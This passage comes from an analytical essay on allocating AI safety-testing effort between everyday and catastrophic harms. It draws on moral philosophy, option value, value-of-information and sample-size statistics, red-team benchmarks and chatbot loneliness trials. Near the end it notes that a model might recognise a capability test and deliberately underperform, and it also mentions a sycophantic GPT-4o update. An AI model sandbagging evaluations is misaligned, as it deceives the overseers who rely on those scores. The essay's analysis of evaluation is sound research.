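The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve looked for a position between these two. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common judgments. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden instead of saving one person from death, but would save one person from death instead of sparing any number a very minor harm. Voorhoeve's principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, works as follows:

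1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. It is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be.
2. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
3. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength. Irrelevant claims count for nothing, however many there are.

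*Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015) gives a test for whether a weaker claim is relevant to a stronger one. The weaker claim is relevant if the person who has it, caring about themselves as much as morality allows, could permissibly put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. Someone facing paraplegia may use their own resources to save their legs instead of a stranger's life, so paraplegia is relevant to death. Someone facing a headache may not use their resources to prevent it instead of saving a stranger's life, so a headache is not relevant to death.

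Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a philosophers' mailing list. About 64% said enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh one death but no number of headaches could. Another 31% said no number of either could. Only 5% thought enough headaches could outweigh a death. Voorhoeve acknowledges that the sample is unrepresentative, but the result suggests that Norcross's conclusion is unpopular even among people who think about such cases.

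The philosopher John Halstead objects that the principle is ad hoc, a compromise adjusted to give the answers people want. Voorhoeve replies that it is normal in ethics to look for principles that explain firm judgments and fit with deeper ideals. In this case, the ideal is respect for each person taken separately.

Choices with more than two options are harder for Voorhoeve's view. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, considers a choice between saving one life, preventing 100 serious injuries and preventing a million headaches. Suppose headaches are relevant to injuries, and injuries to death, but headaches are not relevant to death. Suppose 100 injuries outweigh a life and 1,000 headaches outweigh an injury. Then the injuries beat the life, the headaches beat the injuries, and the life beats the headaches, so every option loses to another.

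Voorhoeve avoids the cycle by comparing each claim with the strongest competing claim anywhere among the options. The headaches then become irrelevant, and preventing the injuries is the best option. Mann accepts that conclusion but argues that the method gives the wrong answer in other cases, and prefers to compare options in pairs. The disagreement matters to a developer because it must choose among many harm categories. If one of them involves deaths, Voorhoeve's method could make minor harms irrelevant to the whole choice.

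Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) argues that groups mixing minor and severe harms raise a further problem. On Mann's figures, a million headaches outweigh 100 injuries. But if one life is added to each side, the headaches become irrelevant because they are now weighed against a death. The injuries then take priority, even though the two lives seem to cancel out. Real harm categories are nearly always mixed in this way, since the same chatbot fault may annoy most users and badly hurt a few.

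These objections make it hard to base a testing budget on Voorhoeve's principle. The principle also assumes an all-or-nothing choice with known outcomes, whereas a developer can divide its effort and works with probabilities. It is more useful as a check on totals made up almost entirely of trivial harms.

### A small chance of death is not a small harm

Category A's average severity of 0.0001 deaths means that one person in 10,000 dies, not that everyone suffers a minor harm like a headache. A's 1,000 victims have claims exactly as strong as those of the people who would die in B, so Scanlon, Norcross and Voorhoeve would all have to count them in full.

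Some philosophers would discount a person's claim in proportion to how unlikely the harm is. This doesn't favor B either. A user in A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, while the average person's chance of dying in B is 1 in 8 million, so the user's claim is 800 times as strong.

Limits on aggregation give a developer a reason to discount some everyday harms. If a model refuses a harmless request from each of a million users and each loses ten minutes, they lose 19 years in total, but no one loses more than ten minutes. Few people would let someone die to give each of those users ten minutes back. This reason for discounting doesn't apply to a suicide, because the person who dies loses everything whether or not anyone else dies that day. Nor does it apply to a ruined life, such as that of a retiree who loses their home to a scam.

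A harm category's total can mislead if it doesn't show how the losses are divided. The $5 billion a year of AI-assisted fraud in the earlier example could mean 50 million people losing $100 each, or 50,000 people losing $100,000 each. On Voorhoeve's view, most of the $100 losses would probably count for nothing against a death, while many of the $100,000 losses would count in full. A developer comparing fraud with pathogens therefore needs to know how much individual victims lose, as well as the total.

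## Harm that cannot be undone

An irreversible harm is one that no later correction can repair or stop. A bank can refund a retiree who has lost savings to a scam, but nobody can bring back a person who dies after following bad medical advice. Even when a harm can't be repaired, stopping it protects the people it would reach next. The deaths in category A can't be undone, but a developer that notices the bad advice can fix the model before the next user asks. In category B, the epidemic can keep spreading after the developer has switched the model off.

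Irreversibility is different from severity. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but calls for no special precautions. A fraud that empties 100,000 bank accounts is severe, but banks can undo most of the damage if they catch the transfers in time.

The line between reversible and irreversible harm is also hard to draw. Sunstein argues that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and a fraud victim with a full refund never gets back the weeks of worry. People can restore a felled forest, but the cost may range from moderate to prohibitive. A developer therefore learns little by asking whether a harm is reversible, and more by asking how much of it would remain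 after the best available correction.

### The value of waiting

The economics of irreversible choices began with nature conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to keep a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. Officials can't undo logging, but if they keep the forest, they can still allow logging later, when they may know more about the forest's value. Keeping it is therefore worth more than a comparison of average benefits suggests. The economist Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year.

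Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, or often just option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it in a way that amounts to

option value = expected value of waiting − expected value of the best choice available now

The option to wait has value even to people who don't dislike risk, because the calculation uses ordinary averages. But waiting gains nothing if it can't reduce the uncertainty.

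For an AI developer, waiting usually means testing before release. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being harmful, and releasing it is worth 10 if it is safe. A test uses resources worth 3 and always detects a harmful model, which the developer then withholds.

| | Release first | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is 80 and nobody can stop it | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 |
| Early withdrawal limits the harm to 10 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 | 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 |

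The model is equally likely to be harmful in both rows, but testing first is better by 5 in the top row and worse by 2 in the bottom row. Knowing in advance whether the model is harmful is worth 9 before subtracting the cost of the test. The option value is therefore 8 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row, and the developer should pay for the test only if it costs less than the option value. If the chance of harm is 10% and the test costs 3, the test is worth buying if more than 30 units of harm would remain after correction.

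### Counting irreversibility once

The remaining harm in this calculation is 80 instead of 10 because the harm is irreversible. A developer that then raised the 80 for the same reason would count irreversibility twice.

This can lead to the wrong choice. If the remaining harm is 20, releasing first is worth 7 and testing first is worth 6. A developer that doubles the 20 will value releasing first at only 5, so it will test first, giving up 3 to prevent an expected harm of 2. Similarly, if category B's million deaths are the toll after governments have done what they can with quarantine and vaccines, the figure already reflects how hard an epidemic is to stop, and raising it for that reason would count the difficulty twice.

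Sunstein describes a second meaning of irreversibility that the calculation leaves out. People mourn an extinct species partly because it was unique and no sum of money can replace it. The same is true of a dead friend. This is a good reason to be wary of putting a price on such losses, but it gives B no advantage over A, since the people who die in A are just as irreplaceable.

### Losses from delay

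Delay can also cause permanent losses. Sunstein's main example is climate change. The judge Richard Posner argued that because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, early cuts in emissions buy an option to stop warming more cheaply later. But a country that closes a power station can't recover the money it spent on building a replacement, so some economists have used the same theory to argue for waiting. Sunstein concludes that the answer depends on the size and likelihood of the losses on each side.

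Delaying a chatbot's release can lead to deaths. In an earlier variation on category A, a chatbot prevented 200 deaths a year on balance. If testing delays its release by three months, about 50 more people die. A decision about whether to run a test should take these deaths into account as well as the testers' salaries.

The best time to pause for safety research is also uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that can pause early or late. An early pause protects more of the development that follows, but what researchers learn from a weak model may not apply to a stronger one. In the model, the fraction of the knowledge that still applies after a capability gain of ΔF is e^(−dΔF), where d measures how quickly findings go out of date. If 60% still applies after one gain, only 36% does after two gains of that size. Stronger models may also make the research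 more productive. Pausing early is best if the research is equally productive at every stage and its findings carry over in full, but neither condition seems likely to hold exactly for AI.

### Learning from live use

The practical argument for prioritizing catastrophic harms in pre-release testing is that developers can correct the faults behind everyday harms after release. Millions of people use a chatbot every day, so a common fault soon produces complaints. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update three days after finishing the release.

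Suppose a model stays in use for one year, and that A and B each have a fix that would prevent half of the 1,000 expected deaths. In either category, testing that finds the fix before release saves 500 lives. In A, a developer that skips the test but notices and fixes the fault after a month still saves 458, so the test saves only 42 more. In B, the first clear sign of danger may be the epidemic itself, in which case monitoring saves nobody and all 500 lives depend on the test.

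This is a strong reason to favour B in testing before release, even though the two categories have equal expected harm and equally good fixes. But it weakens the longer the developer takes to notice the fault in A. If that takes six months, testing first saves 250 lives in A, and if nobody notices all year, it saves 500, the same as in B.

A developer would learn little about B from a cautious trial release. If 1% of users get the model for a month, and the risk is proportional to the number of users and the time, the chance of B's event during the trial is less than one in a million. Even if the event were a hundred times as likely as the developer thought, it would almost certainly not happen during the trial. In a footnote to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI calls past releases an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that new risks may need significant safeguards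 against harms that have never occurred.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* reaches a related result for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. In its model, people can review an agent's actions, reverse the damage, or prevent harm by removing the agent's ability to cause it. When harm is irreversible, no amount of review or reversal can substitute for prevention. For example, staff can often cancel an agent's wrong payment, but if the agent publishes patients' medical records, staff can't undo the disclosure once people have read the records. It is safer to deny the agent access to them.

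However, monitoring is more useful against B than the calculation assumes. A developer that runs the model on its own computers may notice someone repeatedly asking how to make a pathogen, and can close the account long before there is anything to release. The developer cannot undo an epidemic, but it may have several chances to prevent one during the months of preparation.

### How fast to release

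Economists disagree about how quickly to adopt a technology whose harms are unknown, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn about those harms. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) argues that if people discover harms mainly through real use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals the harms sooner. The argument is stronger if society can reverse adoption. Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume instead that society learns about the risks over time, and find that gradual adoption is best.

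*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning. In its model, a company can expand a technology but never shrink it. Expanding reveals more about the harms, while waiting delays the benefits. The regulator may not know what the company has learned, or how much it cares about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best worst-case guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology can grow in each period and is adjusted by the regulator as evidence comes in.

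All three are theoretical models, so they can't show how fast any particular company should move, but they do suggest treating the categories differently. A developer could release a model widely for ordinary questions and learn from the mistakes, as Gans recommends, while restricting its biology and hacking abilities to a few vetted users until the developer knows more.

### Models that nobody can recall

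A developer can correct problems after release only if it still controls the model. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) recounts that Anthropic suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026 after a US government export-control directive, and that the government later lifted the restrictions. Anthropic could suspend access because users reached the models through its own service.

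Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer can publish a corrected version, which most ordinary users will probably adopt, but people who want the fault can keep the old one. A correction might therefore prevent much of the harm from bad medical advice but very little of the harm from fake sexual images. In the example, publishing the weights could move a harm from the bottom row of the table back to the top. A developer of open models therefore has reason to test for some everyday harms as carefully as for catastrophic ones.

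A developer can publish a model's weights in stages but cannot withdraw them afterwards. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models a period in which selected defenders, such as security teams, can use a model before everyone gets the weights. The longer this period lasts, the more likely the defenders are to be ready. But each year of delay has drawbacks, and some harm continues in the meantime.

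A company that switches its model off can't take back what the model has already produced. An attacker who has saved working instructions or malicious software can still use them after the model is withdrawn.

### When correction comes too late

A suicide is the hardest everyday case for the argument from live use, because correcting the chatbot may protect the next person in crisis but cannot help the one who has died. In the calculation for category A, monitoring for a month instead of testing led to 42 deaths. Those people did not volunteer to help find the fault, whereas patients in a drug trial at least know that they are in one and can refuse. If a cheap test could have found the fault, the families can reasonably object that the developer used their relatives as testers.

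A smaller first release reduces this harm. If only 1% of users have the model during the first month, the expected number of avoidable deaths falls from 42 to 0.42. Reviewers can look for dangerous advice without waiting for a death, by checking the roughly 8,300 incidents in which users relied on the model for medical help. They may still miss a fault that appears only in rare conversations.

Slow harms are a different problem. A user who relies on a chatbot for company may drift away from friends over several years without connecting the two. If the harm takes three years to appear and the number of users doubles each year, eight times as many people as at the start will be exposed by the time the first cases come to light. Such harms may also accumulate into something much larger. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for side effects that become visible only after enough time has passed, however widely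 people use the technology. A test that lasts a few weeks would also miss slow harms, so they are a reason to study users over long periods, but they add little to the case for testing either A or B before release.

Monitoring also works only if someone collects the right information. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes an automated system that sorts social media posts about AI to find new kinds of harm. It picked up surges of complaints about the privacy and security of AI agents after particular product releases. Such a system misses people who never post about what happened to them, and the paper also recommends interviews and community audits.

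Raw counts can also mislead by rising while a system becomes safer per use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares harm in two periods and adjusts for how much people used the systems. In its case study of chatbots and self-harm, the estimated number of incidents rose, but use rose faster, so the chatbots appeared to be getting safer per use. A developer needs the rate to tell whether its corrections are working and the total to know how many people are still being hurt. The paper predicts that current and planned laws will add little to the public data on incidents, so outsiders will often be unable to check whether a developer's monitoring is good enough to replace a test.

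Correcting a fault can even cause harm. *Move Fast and Mend Things* also found posts from people grieving over AI companions, and recommends that companies give notice before they shut one down, let users keep their chat histories and phase the service out. A company that discovers a dangerous fault in a companion may have to choose between withdrawing it suddenly, which would distress many users, and withdrawing it slowly, which would leave them exposed to the fault for longer.

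### Severity in human rights guidance

In human rights guidance for companies, irreversibility is instead one of three measures of a harm's severity. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which are not legally binding, list these as scale (how grave the harm is for those affected), scope (how many people it affects) and "irremediable character". A companion guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (United Nations, 2012), defines a harm as irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore the victims to a situation at least as good as before. Money counts as a remedy only if it helps to do that.

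A harm can qualify as severe on just one of these grounds, so it doesn't have to affect many people. Suppose a chatbot encourages one teenager to commit suicide, or classmates use an image generator to make a fake nude of a pupil that then spreads beyond anyone's control. Both cases could rank near the top of a company's list under the UN guidance, but they fall far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which irremediable harms must also meet.

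Under the Principles, a company that can't address every harm at once should start with those that are most severe or that delay would make impossible to remedy. The guide's example of the second kind is an unfairly dismissed worker who may have to move away to find another job, which would make it harder to reinstate them. A chatbot fault that locks people out of their benefits might be similar, since a correction within a week could restore everything, but one after six months would come too late for anyone who had lost their home.

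Including irremediability in severity may resemble the double counting described above, but this matters less here because the Principles rank harms without adding them up. For the same reason, a developer can't use the Principles to work out how many hours to spend on each harm.

The Principles also do not clearly favour A or B. Every death in A is grave and cannot be undone, and the deaths are already happening, so the Principles require the company to provide or cooperate in a remedy as well as prevent more deaths. B would affect far more people, and the guide warns that low probability alone can't justify giving a severe harm lower priority. That rule protects B from neglect, but it sets no minimum probability. Taken literally, it would also forbid a company to set aside a one-in-a-trillion catastrophe solely because it is unlikely.

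## What can be measured and what a test is worth

To divide its testing effort well, a developer needs to know the marginal value of testing in each category, which is the harm averted by one more unit of effort. A ranking by severity, like the one in the UN guidance, doesn't measure this. Another hour of testing on the largest risk averts no harm if no result would change what the developer does, while the same hour spent on a smaller risk may lead directly to a fix.

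### When a test can change a decision

Decision theorists call the worth of a test its value of information:

value of information = expected value of the best decision with the test − expected value of the best decision without it

The value of the information from a test can't be negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore the test (*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026). But it is zero if the developer would do the same thing whatever the test showed. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* distinguishes the value of perfect information, which would remove all uncertainty, from the value of a particular set of data, which can't be higher. According to *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, which covers evidence for medical tests, the value of perfect information depends on how likely the current decision is to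 be wrong and how bad the consequences would be if it were.

In the earlier example of testing before release, a model has a 10% chance of being harmful, and releasing a safe model is worth 10. Suppose now that the test catches only 60% of harmful models but never flags a safe one. The table leaves out the cost of running the test.

| Harm from releasing a harmful model | Best decision without the test | Best decision with the test | Value of the test |
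|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Release: 8 | Release if clean: 8.6 | 0.6 |
| 80 | Release: 1 | Release if clean: 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | Withhold: 0 | Withhold anyway: 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the expected harm that the test misses is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40, far more than the developer's expected gain of 9. The developer would withhold the model even after a clean result, so the test is worth nothing there. The test is worth most when the harm is 90 and nothing once the harm exceeds 225. A perfect test would be worth 9 in the bottom row, so the largest risk may still justify developing a better test.

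A test can change whether a developer releases a model, retrains it, adds safeguards or restricts access. If the developer has already decided to give every new model its strictest biological safeguards, another test of whether a model can explain a known pathogen is worth little, but a test of whether those safeguards work could still change what the developer does.

The formula also assumes that the developer makes the best use of the result. The expert testers' doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update could have been very valuable, but they didn't prevent any harm because OpenAI released the update anyway.

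### What zero failures prove

Tests of everyday harms usually estimate a failure rate, such as the share of conversations in which a model gives dangerous advice. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a model does not fail in n trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which nobody suffered a suspected side effect, and warns that such a result does not show that the drug never causes it.

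| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without a failure | Grading time at ten minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 5 million hours |

Software can grade many answers far more cheaply, but judging whether a laboratory protocol would work may take a specialist.

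*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared eight public test sets with these requirements. Seven were large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, but even the largest, with 2,100 items, was too small to rule out 1 in 1,000. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of showing no failures on AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests.

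The worse a mistake would be, the more evidence a developer needs. Suppose a developer thinks its model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 0.5%, and considers releasing a model with the higher rate 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. By Kaur's formula, it should release the model only after 915 trials without a failure. If the two rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it needs about 92,000 such trials.

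All these numbers depend on the trials being independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If prompts come in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, 3,000 of them give only about as much information as 880 independent prompts. Running each prompt once isn't enough either, because a model can answer the same prompt safely on some attempts and unsafely on others, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found.

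Test prompts also have to resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set with 9,089 real chatbot queries, and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This mismatch matters most for everyday harms. An attacker's requests may look more like the test sets, but Kaur knew of no large public collection that could settle the question.

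Testers can run fewer trials if they know roughly where to look for failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated failure rates well below 0.1% on mathematics problems using importance sampling, which samples the most likely failures more often and then corrects for the oversampling. This saved more trials when the failures were concentrated in a few kinds of problem. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes running every prompt a few times to learn which kinds tend to fail, then using the remaining trials on prompts that have not failed yet but resemble those that have. Neither approach helps much with a kind of failure that nobody has seen.

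### Why rare harms call for capability tests

In category B, one successful user among hundreds of millions could cause an epidemic. A developer that relied on refusal rates would have to rule out extremely rare failures, and even 30 million trials might be too few. A capability evaluation avoids this problem because the developer doesn't need to know how often the model would agree to give dangerous help if it can't give that help at all.

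This can take much less work. In an example from Kaur, a team of skilled testers has a 90% chance of getting dangerous help from a dangerous model and a 10% chance of appearing to get it from an acceptable one. If the team tries and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. An ordinary test set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence when the failure rate in question is 1 in 1,000. But if the team also appeared to succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would reduce the odds by only a third. Developers can estimate the team's chance of success against a dangerous model by trying the method on a model known to have the ability. Kaur finds that developers often build such models but almost never report the result.

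Searching for one clear failure also makes sense when failures are rare. If the failure rate is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000, 520 clean answers change the odds between the two rates by less than 3%, while a single failure among the 520 nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate.

This is much of the reason developers test catastrophic categories for capability and everyday ones for failure rates. A capability test is no longer sufficient once a model has the capability, as Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 did for known biological and chemical weapons. The developer then has to find out how often its safeguards fail. An average failure rate is not enough, because an attacker who finds a way around the safeguards can reuse it and tell others.

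### Dividing 100 units of effort

Suppose A and B each carry 1,000 units of harm, and each unit of testing removes about 1% of the remaining harm in A and 5% in B. If the developer spends a units on A and b units on B,

remaining harm = 1,000e^(−0.01a) + 1,000e^(−0.05b)

The next unit of effort prevents about 10e^(−0.01a) units of harm in A or 50e^(−0.05b) in B. The best division follows from comparing the two:

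1. At the start, a unit of testing prevents about 50 units of harm in B and 10 in A, so it should go to B.
2. The return in B falls as the developer finds the easier faults. It reaches 10 when b = ln(5)/0.05, or about 32. The first 32 units should therefore all go to B.
3. After that, the developer should keep the two returns equal. With 100 units in total, this gives about 43 to B and 57 to A.

| Division of 100 units | Harm left in A | Harm left in B | Total |
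|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 368 | 1,000 | 1,368 |
| All to B | 1,000 | 7 | 1,007 |
| 50 to each | 607 | 82 | 689 |
| 57 to A, 43 to B | 566 | 116 | 682 |

Testing effort is best divided when the next unit of testing would prevent the same amount of harm in either category, here about 5.7 units. Economists call this the rule of equal marginal value. If another unit of testing would prevent more harm in one category than in the other, moving effort to that category would reduce total harm.

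B gets all of a small budget but less than half of a large one, even though the harms and rates are the same in both cases. A larger risk can also get no testing when the budget is small. If A carried 3,000 units of harm instead of 1,000, the first 10 units of testing should still go to B, but with a budget of 100 units, about 75 should go to A.

The rates of 1% and 5% are invented, and swapping them would swap the results. No developer appears to have published real rates. An estimate for A should leave out harm that monitoring would prevent anyway. The exact division matters less when the budget is large. Allocating effort in proportion to expected harm would split a budget of 100 units equally, which leaves only 7 more units of harm than the best division.

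Real testing is also less smooth than these curves. Active Site's laboratory trial was too small to produce a clear result, so a trial half that size would have been even less useful. When a test works only above a certain size, a developer has to compare whole projects instead of single units of testing.

### Measurability as a criterion

OpenAI requires a tracked risk to be measurable. The argument for this rule is that testing effort reduces no harm without a usable test. In the allocation example, a category whose harm falls by 0% per unit of testing should get no testing, however large the harm.

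Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) wrote *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* for regulators applying the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate serious risks. They say a good test resembles real conditions, responds to changes in ability, fits a particular risk and follows sound measurement practice. A test that every model passes does not respond to changes in ability.

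Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to costlier ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. One example is HonestCyberEval, a hacking test that points the model to the flawed part of a program. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to be dangerous, but one that succeeds may still be unable to find flaws by itself. Testers would then use a more realistic and expensive test, such as BountyBench or CyberGym. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled method for weighing what a test reveals against the burden it imposes.

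The case against the criterion is that it favours whatever is already easy to measure. Yu and colleagues criticise safety benchmarks for this, saying they mostly cover well-understood harms and use prompts that are easy to score. Whether a harm is measurable also depends partly on past spending. A developer that has never paid anyone to build a test for emotional dependence can cite the missing test as a reason not to start.

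Suppose no test exists for A, but 20 units of effort could create one as effective as the test for B. A developer that spends all 100 of its units testing B leaves 1,007 units of harm. If it instead spends 20 units successfully creating a test for A and 40 units testing each category, it leaves 271. Trying to create the test would be worthwhile even with a 2% chance of success, because the last 20 units spent testing B prevent only about 12 units of harm. Difficulty measuring a harm is a good reason to postpone routine testing for it, but if the harm is serious, it is also a reason to fund research on how to measure it.

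### Measuring loneliness

Some everyday harms don't appear in any single reply. A chatbot can be polite and accurate every evening while its user gradually stops calling friends, so no set of test prompts would detect the problem. Researchers can detect it by following users over time.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 people finished. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three tasks (personal conversations, impersonal ones or a free choice). Questionnaires covered loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

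On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. At equal levels of use, people with either voice version were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The differences in loneliness were only 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and the advantages of voice faded among heavy users.

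People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for starting levels. But the researchers assigned only the chatbot version and the task, not the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more.

OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), adds that the trial recruited 2,539 people, more than 60% of whom did not complete it. Phang and colleagues also ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million real conversations to look for emotional cues, such as users seeking support. Most of the heavy voice users they studied rarely showed any given cue, but a few showed it in more than half of their conversations.

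Averages can hide harm to such a small group. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial with 981 people would have a 37% chance of including no one who was harmed. For a harm as rare as the deaths in category A, at one in 10,000, the chance would be 91%. Trials of this size can measure common, mild effects, but they have the same sampling problem as benchmarks when an everyday harm affects only a small share of users.

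A later experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and asked them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, chosen at random. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks rather than for company.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group (p = 0.03), and these participants met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or broader wellbeing.

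This is better evidence that chatbots cause some loneliness, because the researchers controlled whether people used AI. But participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the 14-day group dropped out before the final survey. About one in five of the 14-day participants who stayed to the end broke the rules. The effect was also no larger for people who used AI more each day, which gives some support to the idea that loneliness partly explained heavy use in the 2025 trial.

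The effect may depend on the product. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing. It was not randomised, and only 439 of its 1,182 participants returned. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several universities, found that loneliness fell faster among people who had an AI tool built to improve wellbeing than among those who did not.

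A large developer can afford these studies. At the published rates, Zhao and colleagues would have paid participants at most about $40,000 for surveys and for staying off AI, though staff and software cost extra. Time is a bigger obstacle, because a 28-day trial is longer than the 18 days between SecureBio's first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its final report. A developer could instead run trials after release, or test a design that it plans to use in several models.

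The 2025 trial may be more useful to a developer than the 2026 one, even though it provides less evidence about whether chatbots cause loneliness. OpenAI is unlikely to withdraw ChatGPT because of an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, but it can easily change a voice or remind heavy users to take a break. An experiment that compares such options is more likely to change a decision.

### What a capability score leaves out

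Capability evaluations for catastrophic harms raise a different measurement problem. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) analyses the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, which used test scores and other observable evidence to assign each model a safety level. The level was supposed to reflect the risk of catastrophe, which Anthropic could not observe. Kasirzadeh doubts that a higher level reliably meant a higher risk.

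Anthropic assessed models one at a time, although an attacker might combine several that are harmless alone. Its framework also covered only catastrophes that a model causes directly, not indirect ones such as those that follow from an arms race between states. The results of red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, depend on the experts' skill, and a real attacker may be more inventive. Kasirzadeh adds that the framework did too little to hold a company accountable for placing a dangerous model at too low a level.

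People who want to prioritize biological risks share some of these doubts. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should test models before release for abilities that could lead to a pandemic, because there may be little chance to stop one later. But they consider help with "bioweapons planning" too vague to test, since an attacker with a competent plan still needs equipment and practical skill. They want evaluations to measure whether a model makes it substantially easier to do the specific work that could start a pandemic.

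Capability scores can be wrong in either direction. The gap between computer-based and laboratory results in biology suggests that a high score can overstate what a novice could do. A low score can understate the danger if the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms, and this possibility also weakens Kaur's calculations. Kasirzadeh suggests placing models at a higher level as a precaution, even when the estimated risk is lower. OpenAI did something similar when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra in cybersecurity. This caution is sensible for a single uncertain result, but if most results are uncertain, the developer will apply the same safeguards nearly every time and the test will lose its value.

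Even an accurate capability score measures only one step in Righetti's model of an epidemic. The trials of ChatGPT users were flawed, but they measured loneliness in the people affected. OpenAI may have good reasons to track biological weapons and not loneliness, but since loneliness is easier to measure, those reasons must be severity, irreversibility or the harm AI adds.

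## The objection that everyday harms add up and are neglected

On March 28, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later, four researchers known for "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of language models, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and addressed none of the harm AI systems were already doing. The harms they listed were the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

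Critics have since developed this reply into a broader objection to putting catastrophic harms first. It combines five claims, and a person can accept some of them without the others:

1. Everyday harms add up to more than catastrophic ones.
2. They fall mainly on people with little power.
3. They are documented, while catastrophes are speculative.
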